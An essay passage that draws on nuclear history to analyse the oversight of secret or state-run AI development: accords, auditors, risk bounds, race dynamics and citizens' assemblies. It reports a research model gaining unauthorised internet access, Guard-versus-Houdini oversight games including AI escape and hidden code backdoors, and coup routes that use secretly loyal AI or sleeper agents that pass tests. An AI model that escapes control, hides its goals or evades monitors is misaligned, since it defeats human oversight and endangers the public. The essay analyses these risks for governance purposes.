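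In September, Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. This appears to conflict with the government's private rejection of their models, but VandeHei does not say when that happened, so Trump's remark may have been accurate when he made it. The remark resembles Johnson's claim to voters during the 1964 election campaign that only the president could release nuclear weapons.

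### Auditors, evaluators and a pause

Trump made the remark after signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, and hire an independent outside auditor to check it too. A board committee should receive all the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

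The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard. They will report to the board of the company they are auditing, so the board could learn of a serious danger long before the public did.

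Some outside evaluators can already publish their findings. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

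This is much better than having no outsiders inside, as at Los Alamos in 1945. An evaluator with no stake in the product can examine a safety argument and tell the public that it is weak. If the redactions are visible, readers also know that something is missing and can ask about it. However, the evaluators are there because the companies invited them, and they cannot stop a project.

The power to stop mostly belongs to the companies. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, it has since cut off live internet access during this training and built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI took the problem seriously enough to interrupt expensive work. But it also decided for itself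 when training was safe enough to resume, and the people an escaped model could have harmed had no say.

### Five ways to run a dangerous project

The table compares five simplified ways of organising AI development, and a project can move from one to another. The cryptographic discoveries began inside private companies, then became known to a few officials, and are now partly public. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly fit the second row today, although the pressure on Anthropic and the NSA's reported reviews bring them closer to the third.

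| Arrangement | Who knows of a risk | Who accepts it for everyone else | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private and undisclosed | The company's leaders and some of its staff | The company's leaders | The company, unless an employee warns the authorities |
| Private, with the government briefed | The company, a few officials and any evaluators it has let in | The company, with officials' open or silent agreement | The company, and the government if it has the legal power or the company does as it asks |
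| Soft nationalization | The company and the agencies that direct it | Officials and the company together | The president or an agency, through contracts and orders that the company may challenge in court |
| Classified state project | Officials and scientists with clearances, and perhaps a few legislators, as in 1944 | The president and a small group of advisers | The president, or Congress by refusing money if enough members know what it is for |
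| Open public project | Anyone who reads the published risk assessments, though dangerous methods may stay secret | Elected representatives, after a public debate | The government, the legislature or the courts, and voters at the next election |

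## What the nuclear record implies for secret or state-run AI

Writers use the history of the atomic bomb to support opposite conclusions about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected a government AI project much like the Manhattan Project, while others see the Manhattan Project as a warning. The record contains examples for both views, so it is better to test one claim at a time, starting with whether anyone can work out how dangerous an AI system is before building it.

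### The "Compton constant"

According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked AI companies in May 2025 to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that humans would lose control of a superintelligence. He compared this to the Los Alamos physicists' calculation of the risk that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He thought that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the will to agree on safety rules. He said his own calculations gave a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence.

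Tegmark and three of his students had defined the constant in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). They call the story about Compton apocryphal and give his limit as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure Pearl Buck reported. The Guardian gives the limit as one in three million, as Horgan did.

The paper examines a common plan for controlling superintelligence, in which people use a weaker AI they trust to supervise a somewhat stronger one. Once they trust the stronger one, it supervises an even stronger one, and so on. Every step has to work, so a chain of three steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds about 51% of the time.

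The researchers estimated the success rates by having language models play games in which a "Guard" tried to stop or catch a "Houdini". They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 games in 11. They then worked out how skill at each game rose with a model's general ability, and used this to estimate how often the best possible chain could supervise a model 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

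| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that someone has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The last two games imply a failure rate of about 90%, which matches Tegmark's figure. Debate looks much safer only because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

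These games are far removed from human extinction, and Tegmark's 90% goes well beyond what they support. In Wargames, the two sides each listed five actions a month for five simulated months, and a third language model wrote the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. This third model tended to reuse story elements. A scientist called Dr Anya Sharma appeared in 12% of the transcripts as the person the AI was trying to manipulate. Engels and colleagues admit that simulating an escape is very different from escaping, and they offer their method as a first step that others should try in more realistic settings.

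### Why Los Alamos could set a bound

The Los Alamos physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, but they could set upper limits, because nuclei cannot fuse more often than they collide and a bomb cannot release more energy than its fuel contains. LA-602 could therefore exaggerate the danger at each step and still find a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere unlikely.

Nobody knows of a similar limit for a machine more intelligent than its makers. Developers can measure how much computing power the machine uses, but no law of nature connects that amount to what it could persuade people to do or what weapons it could invent.

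The nearest substitute is to show that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe. An AI that cannot break into a poorly defended computer in a test is unlikely to take over a power grid. But this argument weakens with every improvement. After the Trinity test, later bombs of the same size added almost no risk of igniting the nitrogen in the air, because the nitrogen had not changed. Each new AI system, however, differs from the last, so surviving one is weaker evidence that the next is safe.

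Engels and colleagues give a formula for risks that recur in this way. If each new system has a probability *p* of causing a permanent loss of control, and a new one arrives every *τ* years, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after:

t½ = τ × log(½) ÷ log(1 − p)

With a new system every six months, a 1% risk each time gives a half-life of about 34 years, and a 10% risk shortens it to a little over three years.

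Other industries do set numerical limits on risk. The paper cites American limits of one death per 100,000 flying hours for aircraft and one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation for nuclear reactors. Engineers can at least partly check such figures, because planes fly millions of hours and reactor pumps and valves fail often enough to give measurable failure rates. A limit on the risk of human extinction would have to be far stricter, and there are no past cases to check it against.

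Experts disagree widely about the risk of losing control of AI. Engels and colleagues report that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the chance negligible, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put it at 10 to 20%, and that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton considers loss of control the default outcome. Given this disagreement, a company could easily find a respectable method that gave the answer it wanted.

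The formula from Ord and colleagues shows that a company's risk estimate can also be far too low if its argument might be flawed. Suppose a company calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a one-in-ten chance that its argument is flawed and a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe if it is. The real risk is then about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the possible flaw. Agreement among several companies would help less than Tegmark hopes, because they use similar methods and could all make the same mistake.

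The calculation is still worth asking for, mainly to see the reasoning behind it. A company that published its reasoning and estimated the risk at between 0.1% and 20% would tell the public more than one that announced a precise figure but kept its reasoning secret.

### Who may accept the risk

Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not settle who is entitled to accept it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it starts to lift. The driver could jump the gap and save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks first, and any sensible passenger would refuse, whereas people put at risk by a secret AI project get no chance to refuse.

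Governments may have reasons of their own not to ask. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). Suppose the American government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of human extinction, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that cares only about the survival of its own state regards these outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead because 10% is the lower risk.

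Someone in Brazil or Kenya would weigh this differently, because Chinese dominance might be no worse for them than American dominance, and extinction would be much worse than either. The American officials in the example are loyal to their country and may be quite unselfish, but they lack what Dahl calls virtue if the common good includes everyone they put at risk.

The public knows far more about the possible danger of AI than it knew about the danger of the atomic bomb in 1945. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI researchers publicly acknowledged in September 2026 that AI might kill off humanity within the next decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, wrote, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Physicists at Los Alamos could not have published such a warning about the bomb. However, much of the evidence about particular AI systems is secret.

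### The case for secrecy

Theft is a stronger reason for secrecy about AI than it was for secrecy about the bomb. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a great deal of information, but its engineers still needed uranium, reactors and years of work. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) draws the same contrast and points out that AI models spread easily once their weights are public.

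Secrecy can also keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and terrorists. But the nuclear record gives little support for the hope that a secret lead over rivals would leave time for safety work before anyone built something uncontrollable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. In one of them, Toby Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. A developer that left its safety work until the end would then have very little time for it.

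These reasons all support keeping model weights and attack methods secret, but not hiding how often a model evaded its supervisors in a test, unless describing the evasion would show someone how to reproduce it.

### Racing a rival one cannot see

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Without that assumption there would be much less reason to race. They argue that the same assumption makes racing reckless:

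- A rival that expected to end up at another country's mercy might attack its data centres first.
- An AI able to defeat every army on earth would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed for such an advantage would leave them little time to learn how to control it.
- If they kept control, the few people in charge could also overpower their own country's courts and legislature.

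Secrecy is not a good solution, because a rival whose spies can get into the project can keep pace by stealing its results, and a rival whose spies can't get in has more reason to attack. A project this big would also be hard to hide, since it would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.

Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma and give it illustrative scores. If both states hold back, each scores 10. If both race, each scores 1. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, a state scores on average 10q by holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, by racing. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one ninth, so a government can do better by holding back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

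The result depends heavily on the score for winning alone. If that were 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the rival did. A government will accept the low score only if it believes that winning would probably lead to war, an uncontrolled AI or a coup, and it will race if it feels sure of avoiding all three. The disagreement is therefore mostly about these risks, which nobody knows how to calculate.

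Secrecy makes it harder to estimate *q*. The Americans spent about two years racing a German bomb effort that had already foundered. An essay in Common Dreams uses this history to argue against a Manhattan Project for AI. Rivals who cannot see each other's work tend to assume the worst, and each can then cite the other's secrecy to justify its own.

Katzke and Futerman want a treaty, and think satellites, auditors and whistleblowers could verify compliance well enough. They concede that a treaty covering AI in general would probably fail, because AI's military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart. Verification would also become harder if developers learned to train superintelligence on smaller or scattered groups of computers.

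Others would rely on threats. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the great powers deter each other from seeking dominance because each could sabotage the others' AI infrastructure. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Threats against data centres would be unlikely to calm such a crisis.

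### What can happen inside a closed project

Safety testing often happens shortly before a company releases an AI model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that this timing makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. But an AI system can do harm while still inside the company, for example if somebody steals it or the staff put it in charge of important work.

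The evaluation group Apollo Research studied this problem more fully in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Companies will use their most advanced systems before anyone else can, and they may have good reason not to sell them at all. A system that speeds up AI research might be worth more to a company if kept for that research than if sold. If each system helped build the next, the company could make very rapid progress that outsiders could not see. A flaw in one system could also pass into the next. The report adds that these worries would apply to a nationalized project too.

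A closed AI project might rely on an AI to review the work of another AI that the reviewer had helped to build. Nuclear history has no equivalent, because bombs did not help to design other bombs. Konopinski and Teller did review their own work on atmospheric ignition, and that was already a poor safeguard.

A closed project might also help its leaders seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. With enough AI, a leader might be able to govern without anyone's cooperation. Elaine Scarry raised a similar objection to nuclear weapons, which need hardly any soldiers to launch.

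They describe several routes. A head of state could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone inside a project could secretly train an AI to be loyal to them. That AI would pass every test, build the same loyalty into its successors, and act on that loyalty only after the army had adopted those successors. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, write propaganda and break into computers.

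A few people could do so much with AI because they could run many copies of it at once. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a human expert.

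All of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and it could happen in a private company as well as in a state project. The danger is greater if one project is far ahead of the rest. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments not to centralise AI development unless they must do so to reduce other risks. They also want security that guards against a project's most senior people. General Groves's security guarded against spies and talkative workers but not against Groves himself, and it helped him keep Szilard's petition from the president.

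This advice conflicts with the case for secrecy, because every extra person with access to a model might steal it. But the conflict is less severe than it looks, because a court, a legislature or a rival agency could inspect a system without everyone having a copy.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Many critics think AI is too different from nuclear weapons for the history to help. Hatz lists their main objections, including AI's many civilian uses, the role of private companies and the disagreement over how dangerous AI is. She replies that even a failed comparison can be useful, because it is worth knowing when a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. The differences matter, but they do not all favour the same conclusion.

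**Private ownership.** Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with a president who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because they too are individuals whose decisions could eventually harm millions of people. They are less accountable than a president in one way, since voters neither elect them nor can remove them. But a company cannot classify information or imprison people for revealing it, and its staff can resign and complain in public. A state takeover would let voters remove whoever is in charge, but it would also hide much of the information they need to judge that person. That would be a poor trade unless the law also required the project to disclose its risks.

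A state takeover of AI might not improve anyone's motives either. In *Strange Stability* (2026), historian of science Benjamin Wilson describes how Cold War experts gained money and power by advising the government and arguing for arms control in public while working for weapons-makers in private. Tallarita (2026) found in *Why would anyone build it?* that the reasons the atomic scientists gave for building the bomb were "eerily similar" to those of AI developers today.

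**Public release.** Gibbons quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. Release spreads the danger, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. But release also lets people outside the company find a model's faults, much as Japanese scientists learned about fallout by analysing ash from a fishing boat. A model that never leaves a secret laboratory gives outsiders no such evidence to examine, so a secret AI project would be harder for them to check than a programme of bomb tests.

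People who use AI at work learn something about how it fails, whereas civilians had no such experience with atomic bombs. This weakens the claim that the subject is too difficult for citizens to judge. Civilian use also makes a law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 nearly unworkable for AI, because making a whole field of knowledge secret from the start would severely disrupt ordinary businesses. But a useful technology is also harder to restrict, since restrictions take away something people like.

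CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues that the danger from AI is more like nuclear winter than a nuclear strike. It warns that treating AI like a nuclear strike could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. If the harm does build up slowly, there is time for debates and elections, which removes the main excuse for giving one person sole authority. But slow, scattered harm is also hard to trace. Government scientists did not publish a national estimate of the thyroid cancers from the Nevada tests until about 46 years after they began. For this kind of AI risk, the history of fallout is probably a better guide than the history of launch orders, but it would be a bad guide to an AI that escaped and acted within hours.

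### An AI as guardian

In all these cases the guardians are human. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies publicly debated whether people should ever hand decisions to a superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

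In Newsweek, Amodei disputed the Axios report, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

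The idea deserves a serious answer whatever Anthropic's employees believe, because superintelligence would remove one of Dahl's best objections to guardianship. He argued that experts have to specialise, so nobody can know enough about both warheads and Soviet politics. A single AI might know more about each than any human specialist. It would have at least as strong a claim to instrumental knowledge as any guardians in history, though it could not measure the chance of a kind of war that had never happened.

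A superintelligent AI's claim to moral competence is much weaker. In Dahl's example, experts could not settle the choice between two nuclear strategies even when everyone knew the odds, because people could reasonably disagree about whether to avoid the worst outcome or the most likely one. Such an AI could be an excellent adviser, explaining the choice better than anyone and pointing out inconsistencies in people's views, but that would not make its attitude to risk right for everyone else.

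Virtue is the hardest to establish, and there is some direct evidence about it. On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims Anthropic had not intended. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them trustworthy. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

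This reassurance depends on the AI being too limited to abuse the trust placed in it. It stops working as the AI becomes more capable, and nobody would propose an AI as guardian until it was very capable. METR's review covers one company's models in one period, and better methods may come. For now, though, expert evaluators with unusual access cannot confirm the quality that matters most in a guardian.

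A supporter could reply that nobody can look inside a human politician either, and that an AI can at least be tested millions of times. That would be an advantage if behaviour in tests reliably predicted behaviour in use. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", demonstration models that hide their true goals until they get a chance to act on them. Even an AI that is completely loyal could also be a risk, because it might be loyal to the wrong person.

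Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task resembles Dahl's distinction between alienated and delegated authority, but Dahl's depends on whether people can take the authority back, not on the size of the task. A passenger can stop using a driverless car. A government that let AI write its budgets, assess its enemies and check its other AI systems could gradually alienate its authority, even if each handover was sensible. It might keep the legal right to stop but no longer employ anyone who could do the work or tell whether the AI was doing it well.

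AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more optimistic, at least about nuclear weapons. It argues that any proposal to put AI in charge of them would cause an outcry and could end a leader's career, and that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". An open proposal probably would provoke that reaction, but people can only object to a plan they know about, and Eisenhower didn't tell voters when he gave his commanders advance permission to fire nuclear weapons. A government under pressure to react faster than its enemy could give a machine that authority just as secretly.

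### Which institutions would help

**Legislators with security clearances.** The seven congressional leaders who learned about the atomic bomb in 1944 provided almost no check. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did better, successfully pressing for locks on the bombs in Europe, but it mostly demanded more weapons.

A similar committee for AI would need members who doubted the project, its own technical staff and the right to inspect sites without an invitation. It would also need a way to warn other legislators of a serious problem without revealing the details. Pozen's point about secrets applies here, since adding one sceptical lawyer may do more than adding ten people who already agree.

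**Embedded evaluators.** Parker Jones, the Sandia engineer who examined the Goldsboro accident, was honest and well informed, but the public waited 44 years to read his conclusion. Evaluators now working inside AI companies can publish their conclusions. In its review, for example, METR told the public that a company's safety argument was weaker than its conclusion suggested. METR also reported that examples withheld from the public version had made it think Anthropic's monitoring was worse than the public evidence implied, so readers knew to ask about the examples even though they could not see them.

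These evaluators depend on the companies for access. A law could guarantee that access and stop a company from withdrawing it after a critical report. Nationalization might make evaluators more dependent, because they would need clearances to work on a classified project, and the officials they criticised could decide what they could publish. A government that took over AI development without protecting outside evaluation would remove a check that the Manhattan Project never had.

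In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee proposed telling the public how destructive the hydrogen bomb would be while keeping secret how to ignite it. An AI project could similarly publish the largest risk it would accept, its estimate of the actual risk and the main reasons for doubt, while protecting the model weights and any instructions for an attack. It should publish the limit before it knows the estimate, or its leaders will be tempted to choose a limit they can meet.

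Nuclear history suggests two difficulties in overseeing a secret AI project. Information about a danger sometimes reveals how the technology works, as the ash from the Bravo test did. Official statements can also be false, as Lewis Strauss's was when he blamed the wind for the fallout. Published limits would therefore achieve little unless evaluators could see the full evidence and contradict the project's claims in public.

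**Citizens' assemblies.** Someone still has to choose the limit on acceptable risk, and a citizens' assembly like the minipopulus Dahl proposed could do that without seeing any secrets. Long before a particular system existed, its members could discuss how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for a cure for cancer, or to stay ahead of a rival. They could not respond to an emergency or judge whether a model was safe.

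The wording of the question would matter, as it did in the flu experiment. A 1% chance of killing everyone sounds small, but it equals an expected loss of about 80 million lives, so the members should hear both descriptions. They should also be free to reject all the options, because people choosing from someone else's list can come to see a smaller massacre as acceptable.

An assembly drawn only from the country building the AI would repeat the injustice done to the Marshall Islanders, who had no vote in the country that tested bombs on their islands. To avoid this, members would have to come from many countries, including those with no advanced AI. Governments could ignore the assembly's advice, and a government that believed it was losing an AI race probably would. But it would at least have to explain why it was taking a larger risk than the people exposed to it had been willing to accept.
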